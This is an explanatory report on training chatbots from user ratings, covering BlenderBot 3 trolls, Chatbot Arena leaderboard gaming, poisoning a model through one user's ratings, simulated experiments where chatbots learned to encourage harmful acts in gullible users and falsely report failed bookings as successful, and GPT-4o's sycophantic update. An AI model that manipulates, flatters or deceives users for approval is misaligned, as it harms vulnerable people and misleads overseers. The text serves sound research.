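Most messages were good, so a thumbs-up was much less informative than a thumbs-down. But crowdworkers still approved of about half the messages that users had disliked. Some of those users were probably careless or joking. Others may have been right, since they knew what they had meant and the crowdworkers had to guess. The reasons users gave for a thumbs-down helped to separate the more reliable complaints ("off topic") from the less reliable ones ("other").

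### Helpers and trolls

In about a quarter of the conversations, a safety filter flagged more than 5% of the messages. Xu and colleagues called these conversations adversarial. Crowdworkers approved of 45.5% of the messages people wrote in them, compared with 75.4% in the other conversations. The difference was smaller for BlenderBot's messages, with 77.2% approved in adversarial conversations and 85.5% in the others.

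How people heard about the site seems to have affected how they behaved. Visitors who came through a small advertising campaign before the launch were much less hostile. After the launch and the press coverage, many people wanted to talk about divisive politics, or about Meta and its chief executive. Most players behaved well in LIGHT, an earlier text game that gave them points for playing a character well. BlenderBot's visitors got no such reward for writing good dialogue, and they could entertain themselves by making a Meta product say something offensive.

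Developers who train on such data need to know which users to trust. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, compared ways of filtering out "trolls", who give false feedback on purpose. Their method splits the feedback into several parts and trains a model on all but one of them. The model then predicts the labels in the part left out, and the process repeats until every label has a prediction. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the developer discards all of that user's feedback. For other users, the developer discards only the labels that disagree.

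A user's whole record is much stronger evidence than a single label. In an invented example, the predictions disagree with 20% of an honest user's labels and 70% of a troll's, and half of all users are trolls. After one disagreement, the chance that the user is a troll is 78%. After seven disagreements in ten labels, it is 99.7%.

Ju and colleagues tested the filters on a task where users label messages as safe or unsafe. They assigned about ten correctly labelled messages to each simulated user and made half the users trolls. Ordinary trolls gave the wrong label 80% of the time. "Gaslight" trolls submitted only subtly offensive messages and labelled them all safe. The table shows how often the resulting safety classifier was wrong.

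| Filtering | No trolls | Half ordinary trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the trolls | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Discarding both suspicious users and suspicious labels removed most of the damage from ordinary trolls and did little harm when there were no trolls. Every filter in the table did worse than no filter against gaslight trolls. The researchers suggest this is partly because nobody in the data had labelled that kind of message correctly, so the model had no correct examples of it to learn from.

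The filter can also exclude honest people with unusual knowledge or taste. The eBay users who gave one star to the mistranslated bean varieties disagreed with the experts, and a filter trained on the experts' ratings would have counted this disagreement against them.

On real BlenderBot conversations, judging people by their whole record again worked better than judging each message separately, but the check covered only 527 messages and tested whether the method could find poor messages, not false thumbs. The thumbs may have needed less filtering than the messages did, because people who insulted the chatbot could still report its mistakes honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 35.6% of the messages users had marked off topic, about the same as the 38.8% in ordinary conversations.

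### From BlenderBot 3 to BlenderBot 3x

Xu and colleagues used the conversations to train a successor, BlenderBot 3x. They first trained reward models to predict whether a message is good. A model trained on volunteers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was right 80.7% of the time, and filtering out unreliable users raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on paid crowdworkers' labels reached 88.8%, although there were only 22,928 of those labels and 94,428 volunteer ratings. Combining the labels with the filtered ratings gave 89.2%, so the volunteers' ratings added only 0.4 percentage points. The test favours the model trained on crowdworkers' labels, because it counts a prediction as right if it matches what crowdworkers said.

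The chatbot then learned to imitate messages marked as good. For messages marked as bad, a technique called Cringe loss made each word less likely relative to other words to which the model already assigned a high probability.

The researchers used a small version of the chatbot to compare several sources of marks. They scored the resulting replies with their best reward model and by word overlap with replies that experts had approved or written.

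| Source of the marks | Good replies, according to the reward model | Word overlap with experts' replies (0–100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No retraining | 83.3% | 16.52 |
| Volunteers' thumbs alone | 85.1% | 15.22 |
| Reward model trained on volunteers' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.78 |
| Reward model trained on thumbs, paid labels and safety data | 90.4% | 17.48 |

Training directly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings brought no clear gain, but a reward model built from those ratings could label the 96% of messages that nobody had rated. By the first measure, training on the reward model's labels gave most of the benefit of the paid labels. That measure may overstate the result in the last row, because the same reward model labelled the training data and scored the results. By the second measure, the volunteers' judgements helped only slightly.

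For the full-sized chatbot, the researchers used the combined reward model, some hand-written rules and three rounds of training. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of the new model's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the old one. Volunteers on the public site liked 3.47% of its messages, up from 2.12%, and disliked 1.40%, down from 1.63%. These rates come from only 957 conversations, but they also favour the new model, and the volunteers' judgements had less influence on the training than the crowdworkers' did. The improvement shows that conversations with the public are useful training material. It is weaker evidence that the public's likes and dislikes are useful, because much of the judgement came from paid labels.

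### Free answers in exchange for votes

Chatbot Arena offers its users more in return for feedback than BlenderBot did, where pressing a thumb button interrupted the conversation and brought at most an apology. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then reveals the models' names. Visitors get free use of leading models, some of which would otherwise cost money, and the pleasure of finding out which one they preferred. In terms of the MovieLens model, the site makes voting more fun and ties it to something people want.

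The exchange also affects who votes and what they ask. Arena's founders expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the newest models. Such users may ask a riddle just to see which model solves it. Because they don't have to use the answer, they have less reason to check it than someone who needs an email turning down a wedding invitation. But voters see two answers to the same request, so their choice avoids the main weakness of bandit feedback.

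Arena turns votes into scores with the same pairwise formula that reward models use, on a scale like that of chess ratings. A lead of 100 points means that voters should prefer the higher-scoring model about 64% of the time, not counting ties. A lead of 10 points means 51.4%, a difference few users would notice, though it can decide which model ranks first. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain that simple win rates would be inadequate because models face different opponents and beating a strong one should count for more. The formula can also compare models that have never faced each other, if a chain of shared opponents connects them. It relies on preferences being consistent across that chain and on an unbiased sample of votes.

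### Length, lists and bold type

Voters tend to prefer long answers with headings, lists and bold type. This is reasonable if the extra material is useful, but a developer can add length and formatting without improving the content. In August 2024 Arena introduced a correction called style control, which adds differences in style to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B + β₁ × difference in length + β₂ × difference in headings + …)

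The other terms cover lists and bold type. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates each feature's effect (the β values) and the models' scores together. Length had by far the largest effect. Suppose one model beats another 60% of the time but usually writes longer answers, and each wins half the time when their answers have the same length and formatting. Style control would then give the two models equal scores.

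The correction treats padding and useful detail the same way. If better models write longer answers because they include more useful detail, some of their quality will be counted as style and they will lose credit for it. The correction also doesn't adjust for traits it doesn't measure, such as flattery or a confident tone.

Surge AI, a competitor of Arena, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. This would mean that votes are no better than coin tosses at picking the accurate answer, which seems too strong a conclusion because Surge has a commercial interest in the result and even professional translators agree poorly on close comparisons. But individual examples do show voters rewarding a false answer that looked good, as one would expect if they don't check facts. In one case Surge cites, voters preferred an answer that misquoted *The Wizard of Oz*.

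### Llama 4 and the private tests

In early April 2025 Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick entered Chatbot Arena's ranking in second place. Users were puzzled because the model they could download seemed worse than others ranked below it. Meta had entered a different version, which, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, was "optimized for conversationality". Arena published more than 2,000 of its contests and tightened its rules. In a statement quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The version Meta had released came 32nd when Arena tested it. The gap between the two versions suggests how far a developer can raise a score by catering to voters.

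Singh and colleagues published their study later that month. Several of them worked for Cohere, a company with its own models on the leaderboard. They examined two million votes on 243 models and found that some developers were testing many unreleased versions at once. Meta tested 27 before the release of Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March. Developers could then release the version that did best, while the other versions' scores stayed private.

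Picking the highest of several scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical, because each score is partly luck. If 27 copies of one model each have a margin of error of 20 points, the best of them will score about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues entered two copies of one of Cohere's models, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

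LMArena, as the company running the site was then called, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the two copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. This is true, but a developer can exploit chance differences of that size by choosing the higher score. LMArena also objected to a simulation in which private testing raised scores by about 100 points. The size of that increase depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary, and the paper gives different figures in different places (100 points for ten versions, 50 for twenty). LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes arrived.

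New votes remove the effect of luck but not a real difference in appeal, and a developer who tries 27 versions will also find the one that voters like best. LMArena considers this a benefit because the site helps developers "identify their best models". Singh and colleagues consider it overfitting, meaning that the model gets better at winning votes on Arena without improving much elsewhere. Which view is right depends on how closely Arena's voters resemble the people who will use the model, and Maverick's fall is evidence that they can differ. Willison added that hiding the losing scores deprives the public of useful information about how well companies are doing.

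The two sides also disagreed about access. LMArena said that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. Singh and colleagues found no academic group that had done so, and suspected that only some developers knew they could. LMArena promised to state the rule explicitly and, if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to label the model's scores "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes after its release. Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to go further by limiting developers to, for example, three private versions at a time and publishing every score.

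### What developers take from Arena

Developers get both scores and training data from Arena. A company that runs its own model for the site receives every request sent to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. The shares are uneven partly because Arena shows some models far more often than others. At the peak, a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in 34% of a day's contests, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. Visitors come for good answers, so showing them the best models more often also gives the companies behind those models more data.

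LMArena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, saying they made up 40.9% of the total, not about 9%. The two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently. The researchers' 9% includes only fully open-source models, and their total rises to 38.6% when they add models with downloadable weights.

Singh and colleagues tested the value of Arena's data by training a model on different mixtures of examples. When the share from Arena rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. This shows that Arena's requests are distinctive enough for a model to specialise in them. It doesn't establish that scores from human voters would rise as much, because, as LMArena pointed out, ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge.

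Arena has since become a large business. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major lab uses the leaderboard and that paid evaluations bring in $100 million a year at the current rate. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026 (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). Arena now also measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks, which voters find hard to judge at a glance. Volunteers still receive free answers in return for their votes, which now support a company that sells evaluations in the industry it ranks.

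### One user's votes

Someone with a definite aim could do more harm than BlenderBot's trolls, who mostly wanted to amuse themselves. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user could change a model's answers to all users through ordinary requests and ratings alone. After training on feedback that included this user's, small open models became more likely to endorse invented facts and false financial news, and to write insecure code.

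The effect was strongest when the model had to choose between two statements. In one such test, it chose a falsehood about a fictional animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. In answers to open questions, the invented facts rarely appeared without far more malicious feedback, though the insecure code appeared in 60% of answers. The models' scores on a test of general ability hardly changed, so a routine check would not have revealed the problem. Success depended more on the number of malicious ratings than on their share of the total, so a large volume of honest feedback offers little protection. The experiments did not include commercial systems, which may have safeguards.

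Hillel and colleagues call on developers to audit and clean their feedback data, but they did not test any defences. Ju and colleagues' filters might not be enough, because they compare a user's ratings with those predicted from other people's ratings. If only the attacker has rated a subject, the filters have no other ratings to compare, which is much the same problem as with gaslight trolls. Limiting each account's influence, as in Cobot's voting scheme, fails if the attacker opens many accounts.

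A developer could also refuse to learn a factual claim from ratings unless independent sources support it. This would take more work than counting ratings, and it would not address insecure code, which needs separate security tests. For BlenderBot 3x, if a user had written something unsafe, Xu and colleagues excluded the approved messages in that user's conversations from the training data. That rule would catch people who insult the chatbot but would miss an attacker who writes politely.

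## Experiments on training a chatbot for its users' approval

A chatbot trained on users' ratings can learn to manipulate its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested how readily this happens. Collecting real ratings after every round of training would have been expensive, and exposing people with addictions to such a chatbot could have been unethical, so they used language models to simulate the users.

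### Four kinds of conversation

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Another language model wrote about 128,000 openings for four kinds of conversation.

| Setting | What simulated users rated highly | What the chatbot learned to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy: the user is tempted to do something harmful, such as gambling or stealing | Support for the plan | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
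| Booking: the user wants a ticket or a table, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Replies that mentioned no error | Claim that the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice: the user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Later replies, if the user had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Politics: the user's question reveals an opinion | Agreement | Agree with even extreme views |

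In each round, the latest version of the chatbot held new conversations, and a language model rated its replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. Real users press a thumb button only occasionally, but language models imitated this poorly. The researchers therefore treated the top-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the chatbot on these examples using KTO, which needs only single replies marked good or bad, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

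Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme. The original model had behaved acceptably in most of these conversations, so the harmful replies first had to arise through random variation in the chatbot's output before training could reinforce them. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wondered about selling medicines from work to pay for more tickets. The trained chatbot praised the plan and suggested how to hide the theft. Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful after the same training.

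### Two users in a hundred

In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, because many people with a gambling problem would prefer advice that helps them stop. So Williams and colleagues split the therapy users into two groups. "Gameable" users wanted the chatbot to approve of their plans, and the others wanted to be talked out of theirs. The chatbot also received notes about each user, like those a commercial chatbot might keep in its memory. The notes described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

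Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. In a similar run with 10% gameable users, the researchers showed the trained chatbot two versions of the same restaurant owner, who was three days off methamphetamine and thinking of taking more. The chatbot told the dependent version to take the drug and helped the other look for alternatives.

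An invented example shows why training on approval rewards this. Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and users give the following average ratings.

| What the chatbot does | Rating from the 98 | Rating from the 2 | Overall average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives everyone honest advice | 7 | 4 | 6.94 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 |
| Encourages only the 2 | 7 | 9 | 7.04 |

A chatbot that had to treat all users alike would get the best ratings by being honest. If it can tell the two groups apart, it does slightly better by encouraging only the two gameable users. This raises the average rating by just 0.1 points, but in a conversation with a gameable user, encouragement is rated five points higher than honesty, and each update from such a conversation makes encouragement more likely in similar ones. The rarity of gameable users makes these updates less frequent but doesn't change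 their direction. The developer sees the average rating rise, and someone who checked 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of finding nothing wrong.

Training only on the highest and lowest ratings can also give a minority more influence. Among 1,600 conversations, 32 would be with gameable users, and the top sixteenth by rating would contain 100. If all 32 received the highest ratings, they would make up almost a third of the approved examples. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users could have a similar effect if people with strong feelings are more likely to give them.

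The chatbot learned to target gameable users even without notes on which users were gullible. In one variant, half of the users were gameable, and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from notes about gullibility. In another variant, the two groups had identical notes and opening messages, so the chatbot could distinguish them only by how they continued the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

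A cue's reliability should matter more when gameable users are rare. With the ratings in the example, encouraging a user who isn't gameable lowers the rating as much as encouraging a gameable one raises it, so encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, a cue would have to be more than 49 times as common among them as among other users. The researchers' notes were that clear, but the information a real chatbot has about its users may not be.

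### Safeguards that backfired

The researchers first tried adding examples of safe behaviour from public datasets. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harm in the therapy conversations.

Next, the researchers used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried asking it a yes-or-no question, giving it a long list of principles, and having it score harm on a five-point scale. They also tried using the removed conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

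In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead began to steer people away from booking at all, which users would find harder to notice. The filter missed much of this, although its input included the failed booking and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception.

In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned to behave harmfully from the borderline ones that remained. A likely reason is that gameable users still gave their highest ratings to the most encouraging replies that passed the filter, so training continued to favor such replies.

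Standard tests for sycophancy mostly failed to reveal the problem. Williams and colleagues used two tests from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests an answer, and the other checks whether it praises a poem, argument or mathematical solution more when the user likes it. Even chatbots trained entirely on gameable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy chatbot's scores did not differ from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the trained chatbots' test scores but did not make them much safer in therapy conversations.

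These tests contain no signs that a user is gameable, so they are unlikely to trigger behaviour that depends on such signs. A developer can look for this behaviour by having a language model judge replies to the kinds of requests used in training. This method detected open encouragement of harm but often missed subtle steering. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) takes a more direct approach. Its experiments on people in the United States, Britain and India measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change.

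Reading the chatbot's reasoning didn't help much either. When the researchers told the therapy chatbot to write its reasons before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one test, its notes included a claim that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, but the chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts.

### What real people reward

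The simulated users rewarded flattery because they were instructed to, so the experiment does not show whether real people do. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views, and that they sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one.

Later experiments tested this with advice on personal conflicts. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, asked 800 people to recall a conflict from their own lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Half of the chatbots had instructions to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to treat them as the opposite. People rated the quality of the sycophantic chatbot's answers 0.46 points (9%) higher on a seven-point scale. They trusted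 it 8–9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

A quality difference of 0.46 points is modest. Judging from the study's margin of error, a randomly chosen rating of the sycophantic chatbot would be higher than one of the disapproving chatbot about 59% of the time. But a developer who averages many ratings would detect even a small difference, and training would favor the higher-rated behavior.

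Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 people. In that experiment, 801 people read a reply about an imaginary conflict. AI systems had generated all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and the rest that an AI system had. Participants trusted the reply less if they thought it came from an AI system, but its flattery affected their judgement just as much.

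None of the three experiments had a neutral chatbot, so people may have been marking down disapproval rather than rewarding flattery. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, where 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabelled and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best. In a separate experiment with 391 people, participants rated a sycophantic chatbot higher than a neutral one for emotional support, but no better for practical advice or new perspectives.

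More flattery does not always bring higher ratings, however. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money or forecasting share prices. Some discussed each decision with an ordinary chatbot, which was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's first inclination. Others used a version instructed to be more sycophantic, which widened the gap to 59 points. People rated the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing chatbots may already be about as flattering as users want.

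The findings are compatible if ratings rise with agreement up to a point and then fall, but the topics also differed. Someone forecasting a share price has more use for information than someone describing a quarrel, who may want reassurance.

Votes from Chatbot Arena support the idea that the reward for flattery depends on the subject. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each answer agreed with the user. Voters chose the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers agreed equally. The gap of 8.6 percentage points is small and partly justified, because users are often right. But when a user made an invalid moral claim, the gap grew to 23.4 points. In another dataset, annotators from five countries compared answers for a study of diverse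 values. For invalid moral claims, these annotators chose the less agreeable answer more often, by 2.3 points. How much raters reward flattery therefore also depends on who they are and what they have been asked to judge.

### Objections to the simulation

Critics can fairly say that Williams and colleagues built the result into their simulated users. For example, they told the model that supplied the ratings that the user "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". The experiment therefore shows what training does if such people exist, but not how many there are or how strongly they would reward bad advice. The researchers reply that the result requires only a small minority of such users. This is persuasive for therapy, the setting where they tested this, but less so for the other settings.

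Some settings also made bad behaviour unusually easy to learn. The booking tool always failed, and the chatbot was told in its instructions that users would not know about an error unless it told them. In the advice conversations, users who tried something harmful always had a good experience. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these features are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that manipulation could emerge, not to measure how often it would.

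Another objection is that few other training signals counteracted the ratings. Commercial developers also train chatbots to answer correctly and follow safety rules, and that training might outweigh the ratings of a few users. Adding safety data tested this only partly. The added examples came from other conversations, so most probably didn't directly contradict the gameable users' ratings. A stronger test would penalise the chatbot for giving harmful advice to the users who had approved of it.

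Some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond simulations. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Wen and others, from the same year, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Neither that study nor ChatGPT's sycophantic update of April 2025 shows a chatbot singling out vulnerable people, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that chatbots adjust their agreement to the user. Across 14 models, putting a profile of the user before a question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of seven percentage points. They did not train the models on ratings, but the result suggests that such training could amplify existing differences in how chatbots respond to different users.

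Paid raters can be manipulated too, but a chatbot usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can learn only tactics that work on raters in general. A user's messages and saved history let it learn tactics that work on particular kinds of people.

### When changing beliefs is easier than improving answers

A user's approval measures how good the user believes a reply is, so a chatbot can earn more approval by giving better replies or by making its replies seem better. In the booking conversations, the chatbot could not make the booking because the tool was broken, but its ratings were higher when it made the user believe it had. Kongsilp's simulated customers made the same mistake when they thanked an agent that had not carried out their request.

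The argument is strongest when users cannot check a reply before rating it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can test it, so a confident tone will not help a broken formula for long, but someone who asks whether they were right to cut off a friend has no such test. For the argument to hold, the model must also produce replies that change users' beliefs during training, and those replies must score higher than honest ones after any penalties from other signals. If a developer separately checked whether each booking existed and penalised false claims heavily enough, training would no longer favour lying.

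Asking for the rating later can also help, because a traveller who arrives at the airport without a ticket will no longer approve of the chatbot. But this works only if the user learns the truth before giving the rating. If the chatbot has convinced a user that a quarrel was entirely the friend's fault, the user may never apologise or hear the friend's side, and could rate the advice just as highly a month later.

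## ChatGPT's thumbs and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, after it had started using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, whereas the flattering chatbots in the earlier experiments had talked only to simulated users.

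### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost at once that the model flattered them. By Sunday the company agreed, and that night it tried to curb the flattery by changing the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one on 2 May.

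Some of the best-known examples came from people testing how far the flattery went. In a Reddit post highlighted by Willison, a user proposed a business selling "shit on a stick", and ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), describes a user who asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told that it "has potential". In its second explanation, OpenAI acknowledged more serious behaviour, saying the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

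### How a new reward can outweigh the old one

OpenAI trains each version of GPT-4o first to imitate good answers and then to increase several rewards at once, including rewards for answers that are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. They included better use of user feedback, such as the new reward based on thumbs, as well as memory of past conversations and fresher data. OpenAI believes the changes weakened the influence of its main reward, which had kept flattery under control. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and so probably amplified the shift towards flattery.

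The company did not publish how it weighted its rewards, but an invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks whether to spend their savings on a soggy cereal café. One possible answer explains the risks, and another calls the idea brilliant.

| Answer | Main reward | Thumbs reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Flattering | 0.7 | 0.9 |

If w is the weight on thumbs, then

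total reward = (1 − w) × main reward + w × thumbs reward

The honest answer scores 0.9 − 0.3w and the flattering one 0.7 + 0.2w, so the flattering answer scores higher when w is above 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, the honest answer is still ahead, by 0.81 to 0.76, but at 0.5 it is behind, by 0.75 to 0.80. The flattering answer also scores higher if the developer leaves the main reward unchanged and adds the thumbs reward at more than two-thirds of the main reward's weight.

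For any two answers that the rewards rank differently, the weight at which they tie is

w = lead on main reward / (lead on main reward + lead on thumbs reward)

where the first lead belongs to the honest answer and the second to the flattering one. Mild flattery therefore wins first. If opening with "What a great question!" costs 0.02 on the main reward and gains 0.08 on thumbs, it wins at any weight above 0.2. A model trained with a weight of 0.3 would start praising people's questions while still giving them honest advice about the café.

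The formula also shows how changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the weight on thumbs is 0.3 and another change to the training raises the flattering answer's main reward from 0.7 to 0.8. The honest answer still wins with only the other change (0.9 to 0.8) or only the thumbs (0.81 to 0.76), but it loses with both (0.81 to 0.83). Even a gap of 0.02 matters, because every update pushes the model toward the higher reward, and a small gap mostly means that the model takes longer to get there.

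### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on subjects such as maths, coding and general chat, and its safety tests mostly concerned people trying to misuse the model. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. Standard sycophancy tests mostly failed to expose the simulated chatbots that flattered only certain users, but a test would have had a better chance of catching the April model, which openly flattered users in general.

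According to the same investigation, OpenAI's engineers made many versions of the update and picked a handful with high scores for intelligence and safety. They then A/B tested these on some users, and a version known internally as HH performed best. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it each day.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and thought it felt off. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from users than to the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

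The A/B tests were not an independent check, because they relied on the same kind of feedback as the new reward, including thumbs. If users over-reward flattery, training on their thumbs makes the model more flattering, and a test that counts thumbs then counts this as an improvement. In the café example, switching to the flattering answer would raise approval from 60% to 90%.

Testing with new users shows that the model's popularity wasn't a fluke of the ratings it trained on, but the problem remains because new users can share the old users' weakness for praise. Choosing the most popular of several versions then selects again for whatever users over-reward.

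Flattery can affect whether users return each day, as well as how they rate responses with thumbs. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more inclined to use it again. A better check would measure something other than users' satisfaction, such as whether experts judge the café advice to be sound.

The A/B test did not predict the complaints after release, and nobody has fully explained why. The people who complained in public may have been unusually sensitive to flattery. Praise that is pleasant in one answer may also become irritating after fifty, which would fit OpenAI's first explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". User feedback also helped alert OpenAI to the problem, but through complaints in which people explained what was wrong, which a count of thumbs could not show.

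### What thumbs are good for

OpenAI's second explanation still defends thumbs ratings on the grounds that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". The ratings from BlenderBot 3 partly support this. Crowdworkers judged about half of the messages with a thumbs-down to be bad, roughly three times the rate for unrated messages, so "usually" is a bit strong. This is a better argument for using a thumbs-down to find answers worth inspecting than for training a model to collect thumbs-up ratings, which people can also give to an answer that is merely pleasant.

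In April OpenAI promised to change how it used feedback and to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". In May it promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, and to hold back a model over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try new models and comment on them before release.

Satisfaction measured over a longer period should at least fall if users tire of flattery, but that leaves the question of how to measure it. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company had "changed how we use feedback", without describing the change, and that it cared less about how long people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they got what they came for. OpenAI still tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT was useful, although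 HH had done well on daily returns.

### How much was due to the thumbs?

OpenAI said that it added the thumbs reward alongside other changes and believes the combination caused the problem. It called this an "early assessment" and did not publish how much each change contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined HH found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This suggests that user feedback was the main cause, but it doesn't show how much of the effect came from thumbs rather than other kinds of feedback.

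The distinction matters because OpenAI was already training GPT-4o on users' preferences in another form. Schechner and colleagues (2025) report in the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that the company used their choices in training. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on such signals barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but one that OpenAI entered anonymously in Chatbot Arena did far better than expected. Engineers kept using the signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe.

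It is also a little unclear whether the thumbs reward was new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed never to have used thumbs this way before, after collecting them for years. In its first explanation, OpenAI described thumbs as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and it called the reward in this update additional only in its second.

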